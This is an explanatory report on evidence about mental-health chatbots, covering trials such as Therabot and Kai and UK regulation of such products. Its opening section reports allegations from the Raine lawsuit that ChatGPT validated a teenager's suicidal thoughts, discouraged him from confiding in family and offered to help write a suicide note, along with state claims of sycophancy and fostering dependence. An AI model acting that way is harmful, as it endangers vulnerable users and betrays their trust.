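The best-known legal case about these harms concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. According to their complaint, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a suicide note.

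The Raines argue that this followed from the product's design. They say OpenAI built GPT-4o to encourage emotional dependence and released it without adequate safety testing. Their legal claims include defective design, failure to warn users and negligence.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its response of November 2025, the company said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent. The dispute resembles the one about psychosis, since OpenAI points to an existing illness and the family points to what the chatbot added. Either side could cite the number of referrals, which suggests that the safeguards often worked as OpenAI intended, but also that the conversations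 continued after scores of warnings.

Many similar cases have followed. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent, and cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence. California's courts have grouped many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding, which covers 33 cases according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

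On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described bereaved families in San Francisco still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. No court is known to have ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death, so his family's claims and OpenAI's defence both remain untested in court.

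## Evidence that chatbots can help

Several randomised controlled trials published since 2025 suggest that chatbots can reduce symptoms of depression, and perhaps of anxiety, for at least some weeks. In these trials, researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot or a comparison group, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The results cover both people who got better and people who got worse, including those who would never have mentioned a chatbot to a therapist. If the chatbot group does better on average, the gains outweigh the losses on whatever the researchers measured.

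Evidence that chatbots can help is the best reason not to read the BPS warning as proof that they do more harm than good. Most practitioners could be right that AI is harming some of their clients even if it helps more people than it harms. This argument is weakest for rare and severe harms, which a small trial can easily miss. If a chatbot led one user in 1,000 to attempt suicide, a trial that gave it to 100 people would have about a 90% chance of recording no such attempt.

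### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States have been developing since 2019. They further trained its language model on therapy dialogues prepared by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, NEJM AI, March 2025) reports on 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems.

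The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted its users every day, and they could also start a conversation whenever they liked. They kept access for another four weeks without prompts.

The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, gives the results for depression on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. Clinicians usually regard a fall of five points as meaningful, and Therabot's users exceeded that on average, but by eight weeks the people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as much.

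Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. These percentages compare Therabot's users with their own earlier scores, not with the waiting list. If the 51% corresponds to the fall of 7.93 points, users started at about 15.5, and a waiting-list group with the same starting score would have improved by about 27%. Therabot would then account for roughly half of the 51% reduction.

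For anxiety, Therabot's advantage over the waiting list was 0.84 standard deviations at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. Researchers conventionally call effects of this size large or close to large. For weight concerns, the advantage was 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight, but the range of uncertainty for the eight-week figure runs from 0.07, which is almost no effect, to 1.18, which is a very large one.

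Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compared the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". But the trial had no therapy group, so that comparison relies on patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill. Heinz and colleagues call for a direct comparison with in-person therapy.

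Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Participants sent about 26,000 messages, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000. But counting both kinds of intervention, they stepped in about once for every four people who had the chatbot. Nobody knows what would have happened without the staff.

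Michael Heinz, first author on the best-known study supporting chatbots, said that no generative AI agent is "ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. He therefore agrees with most of the practitioners who responded to the BPS that clinical oversight is needed.

The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, which can affect how people rate their own symptoms. They had volunteered for an AI study, and about 60% had a university degree. The Mental Elf also notes that about 27% were receiving other treatment. In a letter that MindSite News published as *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network criticised the methods and accused the researchers of bias.

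Heinz and Jacobson have since founded a company to bring Therabot to the public, which gives them a financial interest in its success. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Therabot was still in beta testing in July 2026, and trials in several clinical settings were finishing or about to start.

### Why the comparison decides the answer

People on a waiting list often improve without treatment. Many join a trial when they feel at their worst, and some would feel better a month later anyway. Researchers therefore have to compare a chatbot's users with similar people who did not use it, and the result depends on what those people received instead. The following numbers are invented.

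| What people received | Average fall in depression score | Chatbot's result by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A place on a waiting list | 3 points | 3 points better |
| A self-help leaflet | 5 points | 1 point better |
| A chatbot | 6 points | – |
| Sessions with a therapist | 10 points | 4 points worse |

The chatbot's maker could truthfully advertise twice the improvement of a waiting list, while a therapists' association could point out that clients lose 40% of the benefit of therapy. The waiting-list comparison may also slightly overstate the chatbot's advantage over offering people no help, because those who expect treatment soon may put off looking for help elsewhere.

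Whether a chatbot helps the public overall depends on what its users would otherwise have done. On the invented numbers, if 70 of 100 users would have had no help and 30 would have seen a therapist, the first group gains 210 points in total and the second loses 120, so the chatbot does good overall. If the split is 50 to 50, the first group gains 150 and the second loses 200, so the same chatbot does harm overall.

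The number of people with no alternative to a chatbot is unknown and easy to overstate. According to NHS England statistics from June 2026, cited by SmarterArticles, the median NHS Talking Therapies service, which treats adults with depression and anxiety, starts treatment 21 days after referral. An adult in England who is willing to ask for help may therefore be able to see a therapist in three weeks. Comparing chatbots with a waiting list makes more sense for people who would never ask for help, and for children and people with severe illness, who often wait much longer.

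*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 299 American adults who used a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. Within ten weeks, depression fell by an average of 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, though the researchers classed 57.2% of participants as not responding. The average improvements were large, but the study had no comparison group, so some or all of the change could have come from time, other treatment or a return to people's usual mood.

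Two trials with comparison groups show how misleading such figures can be. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, young adults became less anxious whether AI or a peer counsellor delivered the therapy. But in the main analysis, neither group did significantly better than people who received nothing. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI therapies for social anxiety disorder, one therapy's users improved by 0.71 standard deviations on a measure of general anxiety, but their advantage over the waiting list was only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance. General anxiety was a secondary measure, so this result does not show whether the therapies helped with social anxiety.

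### Newer trials against therapy and self-help

In a much larger trial, researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). After 12 weeks, the Kai group scored 2.17 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the therapy group and 2.15 points lower than the waiting-list group.

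Together, those two differences imply that group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Kai therefore outperformed a therapy that apparently had not worked for anxiety, which is less impressive than outperforming an effective one. For depression, ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* describes the results of Kai and group therapy as similar, and Kai beat the waiting list by about two points on the PHQ-9. Kai made no significant difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

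Three months after treatment ended, the Kai group was still 2.08 points less anxious and 1.79 points less depressed than the waiting-list group. This is useful evidence because most chatbot trials stop after a few weeks, and a 2024 study that SmarterArticles cites found no substantial effect at three months.

The researchers also recorded minor, temporary increases in distress in four of the 336 people assigned to Kai and five of the 331 assigned to group therapy. There were no serious adverse events. These results are reassuring about common harms, but seeing no serious events among 336 Kai users is compatible with a true rate of such events as high as about one in 110.

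Kai's users also had human backup. A support team is available at all hours, and the system alerts it to signs of acute distress, according to a news release on EurekAlert!. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes the researchers' view that conversational AI is "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* describes a trial with the same three arms among 977 Israeli students. It may be the same trial, although the numbers differ. The students' average depression and anxiety scores were in the mild range at the start, and the researchers excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. Only 64.4% completed the three-month follow-up, so the later results could be misleading if people who felt worse were more likely to drop out.

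Comparing a chatbot with self-help is a harder test than comparing it with a waiting list, because anyone can get a workbook immediately and at little cost. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared an app from the London company Limbic with a digital workbook. People engaged more with the app, but symptoms fell by a similar amount with either one. Greater engagement may still matter over a longer period if people would otherwise abandon the exercises. Most of the researchers worked at Limbic or had links to it.

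Reviews that pool many trials find a modest benefit. Jun-Seok Sohn and colleagues analysed 39 trials in a paper published in March 2026 and summarised by SmarterArticles. They found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.31 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. An effect of 0.31 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the trials to be at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew whether they were talking to a chatbot. They also found signs that trials with disappointing results for depression had gone unpublished, in which case the true effect is smaller.

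A narrower analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, supports a benefit for depression but not for anxiety. Chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies, but had almost no effect on anxiety (0.03) across eight. The Kai trial found a clear effect on anxiety, so the benefit may depend on the chatbot, its users or what it was compared with. The evidence that chatbots can help is stronger for depression than for anxiety.

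### The Nature Medicine study and David Harley's response

In March 2026, Nature Medicine published *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems et al., 2026), which drew headlines about AI outperforming therapists. The study tested software that Limbic adds to a general language model to guide its clinical reasoning. The researchers randomly assigned 227 people to a session with an ordinary model, the same model with Limbic's layer, or a licensed human therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the transcripts for skill in CBT without knowing who or what had conducted the session.

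Models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than ordinary models and also outscored the human therapists. Participants rated the AI and the human therapists about equally. The study is good evidence that a language model with clinical guidance can conduct a session that experts rate highly.

But a skilled session does not necessarily lead to recovery, and the randomised part of the study did not measure whether anyone was better a month later. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), only six human therapists took part, and each participant had one session by text. Six therapists are a small sample of the profession. The text format also favoured the language model, because the therapists could not see or hear their clients.

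Limbic reports recovery figures from ordinary use of its app, including by patients in NHS Talking Therapies who were also seeing a therapist. About 52% of the people with the most exposure to the clinical layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Nobody assigned people to these groups, so the difference could exist even if the layer had no effect on recovery. The layer is most active during structured therapy sessions, so the people with the most exposure may have been more motivated or well enough to keep going.

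Perryman (2026) describes a less favourable result in *AI Chatbots Show Promise in Therapy, But Can They Deliver Personalised Care?* In the study, 65 students each had a 30-minute session with a chatbot set up to deliver CBT. The chatbot reached the minimum standard for competence in 30 of the sessions and scored slightly below the average for human practitioners. Its performance varied considerably between sessions, which is less of a risk with a human therapist of known competence.

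David Harley, who chairs the BPS's Cyberpsychology Section, welcomed the approach in the Nature Medicine study. FoxxeLabs' *AI-Based CBT Outperforms Human Therapists, Raising New Questions About Digital Dependency* quotes him as calling targeted training "an improvement on more 'open' solutions such as generative AI systems". He expected it to reduce harm by providing stronger safeguards and producing fewer hallucinations.

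Limbic's system is itself generative, since it runs on models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so Harley's distinction is best understood as one between a model that clinicians have constrained and one that anybody can use for anything. He also qualified his endorsement of the product, citing work by Perlis and colleagues to warn that dependence on AI may already be an emerging trend, accompanied by depression and anxiety. Specialised training would not necessarily prevent dependence, because people may return more often to a chatbot that helps them.

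Harley made these comments seven months before the warning, so at least one senior figure in the society already thought that a chatbot's design makes a real difference to its safety.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

People who doubt the evidence often say that only 16% of language-model chatbots for mental health have been rigorously tested. SmarterArticles traced the figure through an April 2026 preprint to a 2025 review in World Psychiatry by Hua, Siddals, Ma and colleagues.

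Researchers reviewed 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 and sorted them into three stages. Bench tests check whether a chatbot works technically, pilot studies test whether people will use it, and efficacy studies test whether symptoms improve. Among the studies of language-model chatbots, 16% tested efficacy and 77% were in early validation. Across all 160 studies, including those of older chatbots with scripted rules, 47% tested efficacy.

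The 16% is a share of published studies, not of chatbots. Ten studies might concern one product, and the figure excludes products that nobody has studied. The figure is also not a success rate, since an efficacy study counts whether or not symptoms improved. The review ends in 2024, so it leaves out the Therabot results and everything published since.

Research on efficacy can progress rapidly even when efficacy studies are a low share of those published. If researchers publish four efficacy studies and four bench tests one year, then eight efficacy studies and 42 bench tests the next, the number of efficacy studies doubles while their share falls from 50% to 16%. Something like this may have happened, because bench tests of language models are quick and cheap.

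SmarterArticles argues that the evidence is almost certainly worse for products on sale, because the review covers only the academic literature. That is probably right if each app counts equally. But a few general-purpose chatbots account for much of the use, so the public would learn more from a handful of good trials of those than from a trial of every small app.

### How far the results apply to ChatGPT and its rivals

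Most people who seek support from a chatbot use a general-purpose one, but most of these trials tested purpose-built products. Therabot's users had daily prompts, a program based on therapy and staff who checked the chatbot's replies. ChatGPT users have none of these. They also choose how long to talk and what to ask for, and they may be too seriously ill to qualify for a trial.

The most direct evidence comes from *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), which analysed data from 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. One group used ChatMind, a purpose-built therapy chatbot. Another talked to ChatGPT three times a week, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them. A third only filled in questionnaires and agreed not to use a chatbot for psychological help.

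After three weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind than in the third group, and by 0.44 more with ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure. Of the ChatGPT users, 62% completed all nine conversations, compared with 39% of ChatMind users. The researchers recorded no safety incidents, although they relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards.

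This is fairly weak evidence that an ordinary chatbot can help people with low mood. A second depression questionnaire showed no significant benefit, and neither did the measures of anxiety and wellbeing. The researchers treated the comparison between ChatGPT and no intervention as exploratory and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran, which raises the chance of a false positive. With so few participants, they could also have missed a moderate difference between the two chatbots. The ChatGPT models in the trial, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, are now old.

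*Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) reports a small trial in which researchers assigned 60 Afghan women to GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic, non-judgemental and sensitive to trauma, to GPT-4 without those instructions, or to a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly more in the group using the instructed version than in either of the other groups. The researchers concluded that the improvement was due more to the instructions than to the model alone. If they are right, results for a carefully instructed chatbot may not apply to the same model without such instructions.

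The four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues also found no sign of a lasting benefit from emotional conversations with AI, although its participants came from the general population and so had less room to improve than people with depression.

On current evidence, a general-purpose chatbot may relieve mild depression for a few weeks. None of these trials tested unsupervised use of such a chatbot by people with severe depression or active suicidal thoughts, and an ethics committee would have good reason not to approve one that did. The evidence is therefore most limited for the users practitioners have most reason to worry about.

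### The state of the evidence in the UK

*Digital and AI tools in mental health care*, a briefing that the charity Centre for Mental Health published on 25 November 2026, makes a similar distinction. Its author, Leia Clifton, finds an established evidence base for digital and AI tools that support human contact without replacing it. These tools respond to a need that a clinician or support worker has already identified. They can widen access, offer flexible early support and help people who avoid services because of stigma.

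That finding covers digital tools in general, some of which are much older and simpler than chatbots that run on language models, so it does not prove that such chatbots work. It does fit the trials, though, since staff supported both Therabot and Kai, and Limbic's app supplements therapy in the NHS.

In July, the Centre for Mental Health (2026) published a more critical paper by David Gilbert, a patient empowerment expert who has himself asked AI for help with his mental health. Gilbert found significant gaps in evidence, accountability and patient safety, and warned that AI tools could increase inequality. That effect is hard to detect in trials where most volunteers are students or graduates.

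Clifton's briefing calls for urgent research on smartphone apps and general-purpose chatbots, along with regulation and public guidance. A British trial could address the main gap by offering people newly referred to NHS Talking Therapies a general-purpose chatbot, a self-help workbook or the usual wait, with staff on call for emergencies. If the researchers also recorded how many people in each group attended their first appointment, they could see whether the chatbot helped people while they waited or kept them from seeing a therapist.

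## What UK law covers and what it leaves out

A company can offer the British public a chatbot that talks to people about their depression without any regulator checking it first, but "unregulated" is too strong a word. Medical device law applies if the company claims that the chatbot treats depression. Data protection and consumer law apply to chatbots in general, and online safety law applies to some of them. Which laws apply depends mainly on what the company says about the product and how it works, and much less on what people use it for.

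### How the MHRA identifies a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. AI is not exempt (*National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare*, Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2026).

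The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance last revised in July 2026, explains how the agency applies this definition to mental health products. The first question is whether the product has a medical purpose. To have one, it must perform a clinical task, such as monitoring or treatment, and target a condition or symptoms at a level that clinicians could diagnose or would consider clinically relevant. An app that tracks anxiety levels meets both requirements, but one that tracks an athlete's mental performance fails the second because it targets no condition.

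A product can have a medical purpose even if its maker does not name a diagnosis. "Low mood" is enough if the maker implies that people with clinical depression could use the product. Small changes of wording can therefore change a product's legal status, even if its code stays the same. In one of the MHRA's examples, an app for poor sleep has no medical purpose because its maker says it is only for wellbeing and for sleep problems too mild to be part of a diagnosable condition. In another, a sleep app has a medical purpose because its maker says it can prevent depression and anxiety.

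The MHRA looks for a product's intended purpose in its labelling, instructions, technical documents and promotional material, including social media posts. It says that typical users' understanding of the product and how people actually use it can also help establish that purpose. A recommendation from an NHS service points towards a medical purpose, as does giving users the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and letting them continue whatever they score.

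The agency then asks whether the software does enough to count as a device. Software has low functionality if it only stores or passes on information, shows fixed content or does calculations that users can easily check. It has high functionality if it personalises its output, does calculations that users cannot easily check or uses AI. Only software with both a medical purpose and high functionality is likely to be a device. A digital workbook that shows every reader the same chapters on depression would therefore fall outside the rules.

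The MHRA lists an "AI coach / companion / therapist" as high functionality, along with a generative AI chatbot that only asks new users for their name, date of birth and symptoms. Products based on language models therefore almost always count as high functionality, so the outcome depends on the first question.

### Three chatbots under the rules

Suppose three companies build chatbots on the same language model. A user tells each chatbot that he has been depressed for months and can hardly get out of bed. Each suggests planning one small activity for the next morning, a common technique in cognitive behavioural therapy, and asks him to report back.

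The first company sells its chatbot as a treatment for depression. The chatbot is a medical device because treatment is a clinical task, depression is a condition and the product uses AI. The company breaks the law if it sells the chatbot in the UK without meeting the device rules.

The second company sells a "wellbeing companion" for everyday stress. If everything the company says and does fits that description, the product has no medical purpose and is not a medical device. The MHRA gives the example of a maker whose website mentions only wellbeing. If the maker's social media posts suggest that the product reduces the risk of depression, or if GPs and their colleagues regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression, the MHRA can infer a medical purpose. The maker must then treat the product as a device, or remove the references to mental health conditions and ensure that nobody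 recommends or uses it for a medical purpose.

The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a real product near this boundary, which came up at the workshop the agency held on 5 February 2026. Numan, a digital healthcare provider, presents its AI health coach as a wellness tool and planned to have it explain users' blood test results. Delegates thought the coach would approach the boundary once it used a person's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. A wellbeing companion that began to interpret users' depression scores would raise the same problem.

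The third company offers a general-purpose chatbot. The MHRA's guidance has no example of one, so the chatbot's status has to be inferred. The company offers it for any use and does not claim that it treats anything, so it most likely has no medical purpose and is not a medical device. The depressed user still gets the same advice from it as from the first company's regulated product.

The MHRA says that actual use can be evidence of intended purpose, which is an argument for treating chatbots as medical devices. Makers know that many people bring their distress to chatbots, and OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. But knowing about a use is different from intending it. People also type their symptoms into search engines, and that alone does not turn a search engine into a medical device. The remedy in the MHRA's wellbeing example, stopping people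 from using the product for a medical purpose, would hardly work either, because a company cannot easily do that when its chatbot lets them discuss almost anything.

A disclaimer matters because the maker's statements are the main evidence of what a product is for. The third company would strengthen its case for staying outside the device rules by saying its chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment. The same disclaimer would barely help a company whose adverts promise relief from depression.

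Delegates at the MHRA workshop considered disclaimers such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient, and wanted a product's actual functionality and risks to decide whether it is a medical device. They also distinguished between a chatbot that tells users they may have a disease and one that tells them they do, which they thought was likely to be a device. That distinction would be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which may do both. The MHRA states that the workshop report is not its policy.

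The rules may also discourage makers from being open about what their chatbots can do. The MHRA's list of clinical tasks includes assessing risk, screening people and flagging danger. A general-purpose chatbot that asks a suicidal user about plans and means is doing some of these tasks, and it scores better on researchers' crisis tests as a result. Promoting this ability as a health feature would give the MHRA more reason to classify the chatbot as a medical device. A maker runs less risk of that if it improves the same replies but says little about them.

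| | Chatbot sold to treat depression | "Wellbeing companion" | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical purpose | Yes | Only if marketing or use implies one | Probably not |
| Functionality | High | High | High |
| Medical device | Yes | Depends on the first answer | Probably not |
| Duties under device law | Evidence, registration and monitoring | None while it stays outside the rules | Probably none |

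### What follows for a product that qualifies

The maker of a medical device must assess its risks, gather evidence that it is safe and works for its stated purpose, and register it with the MHRA. After release, the maker must keep monitoring the device and review every change to it, which for a therapy chatbot would include a new version of the underlying language model. That review could matter a great deal, because a new model can be less safe than the one it replaces.

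A device's class determines how much outside scrutiny it gets. In Great Britain, software that does not diagnose anything or control another device usually falls into Class I, the lowest class. The maker of a Class I device certifies that it meets the rules. An independent organisation called an approved body must check devices in Class IIa and above.

The chatbot sold to treat depression would therefore probably be in Class I if it offered only treatment. If it also told users they probably had depression, it could be in Class IIa, because the MHRA says even an indicative diagnosis may be enough when the user is a member of the public.

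Northern Ireland follows European Union rules, which put almost all mental health software that qualifies as a device in Class IIa or higher. Many app stores treat the UK as a single market, so the MHRA tells makers who use them to comply with both Great Britain's rules and the EU's. On that advice, the treatment chatbot would need independent approval to appear in such a store, but its maker could self-certify it for release only in Great Britain.

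A Class I chatbot is regulated, but possibly nobody outside the company has examined it. The class system also doesn't address some of the practitioners' worries well. According to the MHRA's workshop report, the classification rules have historically focused on physical harm, while the harms of AI may be indirect or affect how people think. The harm from a chatbot that gradually makes someone more dependent on it is harder to classify than the harm from a faulty insulin pump.

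NHS services may also require a product to meet the health service's own approval standards, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, may review the evidence for it. Clients who get an app through the NHS may therefore benefit from checks that do not apply when they download one themselves.

Device law does not require makers of products outside its scope to monitor safety after release. If a general-purpose chatbot encourages a user to stop taking medication and the user ends up in hospital, the company has no duty under device law to look for cases like this or report them to the MHRA. This is one reason so little is known about how often chatbots harm people.

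### The Online Safety Act and one-to-one chatbots

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires some internet companies to assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users, especially children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine companies that break it. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (18 December 2025) explains that the Act applies to services where users can share content with each other, to search services and to services that publish pornography.

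A chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it replies, and it cannot generate pornography. The law firm CMS gives Replika as an example of an app that the Act may not cover, because its users talk to an AI companion but not to other users.

Parliament wrote these categories with social media and search engines in mind, and they fit mental health risks poorly. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether her cuts need stitches. The Act defines a search engine as a function that lets users search more than one website or database, according to Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, so a chatbot that can look through several websites may count as a search service. A chatbot that answers only from its language model may have no duties under the Act, although the girl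 is in the same danger and may get the same answer.

The largest general-purpose chatbots can search the web, so the Act probably applies to them at least in part. It is less clear whether the Act covers replies they produce without searching. The rules on sharing content are more likely to apply to a service such as Character.AI, where users can create characters for others to talk to.

Ministers have promised to close this gap. On 16 February 2026 the government announced that it would bring chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). The immediate cause was the use of a chatbot to create sexualised images, including images of child abuse, rather than concern about mental health. CREATe, a research centre that studies copyright and technology law, cites a Financial Times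 report that the aim was to bring Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT "clearly within the scope" of the Act.

The government planned to do this through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The lawyer Lauro Fava objected in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* that chatbots would probably need their own rules, which would further complicate an Act that was already too prescriptive. DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026) describes separate amendments, made through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, that would give the government new powers to restrict children's access to online services.

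By late May, ministers had new powers to change the Online Safety Act but had not yet used them. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* describes new Acts of Parliament under which the government was expected to make these changes through secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers make under powers Parliament has given them. In June and July the government announced further plans for children, including a social media ban for under-16s.

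On 28 August, Griffiths (2026), who leads Ofcom's online safety work, told online companies in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance* that these latest announcements had not changed their current obligations. Griffiths was writing to companies already covered by the Act, so the letter does not settle the legal position of every chatbot. It does suggest that the conditions Ofcom set out in December 2025 still applied in late August.

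Even if ministers extend the illegal content duties to every chatbot, those duties will cover only a small part of what worries practitioners. Practitioners' concerns about missing oversight and inaccurate information are mostly about legal conversations. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England and Wales, so a reply that urged a user to kill himself would be an obvious case for enforcement. But it is legal for a chatbot to tell a socially anxious man that he may skip a dinner, agree that his colleagues dislike him or fail to ask whether he is safe.

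### Data protection, consumer law and liability

Data protection law applies to chatbot companies whether or not their products are medical devices, including foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK. The UK General Data Protection Regulation treats health information as special category data, which has stricter conditions on its use. Explicit consent is the best-known way to meet those conditions. Users can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

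These rules address users' privacy worries but do much less about bad advice. If a chatbot wrongly records that a user has bipolar disorder, she can ask the company to correct the record because it is inaccurate personal data. She has no such right if the chatbot gives her wrong general information about lithium, because that information is not about her.

Consumer law deals more directly with the product. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, match its description and be fit for any purpose the customer made known before buying it. People who use a free version have much weaker rights under that Act. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading marketing and specifically bans false claims that a product can cure an illness. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide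 turnover for breaking these rules.

A company that advertised an untested app as a cure for depression could therefore breach both device law and consumer law. But both laws depend largely on what a company claims, and makers of general-purpose chatbots usually claim little about mental health. Someone who pays for such a chatbot to help with work emails, and later asks it about panic attacks, would struggle to show that the product was not as described.

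A disclaimer protects a company less in a claim for compensation. Under the Consumer Rights Act, businesses cannot use their terms to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence. A bereaved family could therefore sue a chatbot's maker despite a warning in the terms of use. They would still have to prove that the company owed the user a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the death. Causation is also central to the Raine family's case against OpenAI in California.

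The claim would have to be against a company or a person, because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* attributes this conclusion to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts led by one of the country's most senior judges, which was preparing a fuller statement on liability for harm from AI. Such a statement can guide judges but does not bind them. A court case also comes after the harm, and few people in acute distress are able to bring one.

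### Protected titles and voluntary registers

The law on human practitioners also has gaps. Only people on the Health and Care Professions Council's register may call themselves a "clinical psychologist", "counselling psychologist" or "practitioner psychologist", among other protected titles. Using one of these titles to deceive people is a criminal offence. "Psychologist" alone is not protected, because many psychologists do research or teach and never see clients.

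The law doesn't protect the titles "counsellor" and "psychotherapist" either. Anyone in the UK can use them and charge for sessions without any training. Bodies such as BACP and the NCPS keep voluntary registers of practitioners who meet their standards. The Professional Standards Authority for Health and Social Care, a public body, accredits such registers. Its chair, Caroline Corby, mentions the "Accredited Registers we oversee" in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

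A voluntary register gives clients somewhere to complain, and the body that runs it can expel a member for serious misconduct, but the expelled member can go on practising under the same title. The Health and Care Professions Council has more power, because a clinical psychologist it strikes off can no longer lawfully use that title.

"AI counsellor" and "AI therapist" therefore contain no protected title. It is less clear whether a company commits an offence if its chatbot calls itself a clinical psychologist, because Parliament wrote the offence for people who misdescribe themselves. The company might more easily break the rules on misleading marketing.

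Some of the practitioners in the BPS survey may therefore have no statutory regulator, but this does not make them as risky as chatbots. Practitioners on an accredited register have trained, have agreed to a code of ethics and can be removed from it. A flaw in a popular chatbot can also affect many thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas an incompetent counsellor might see 20 clients a week. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop similarly warned that even a low error rate can put many patients at risk once a product is widely used.

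### The National Commission and the government's response

When the BPS issued its warning, the government had already accepted a plan to reform the regulation of AI in healthcare. In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, contains the commission's 44 recommendations. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all of them on 6 October, just over three weeks before Newton reported the warning.

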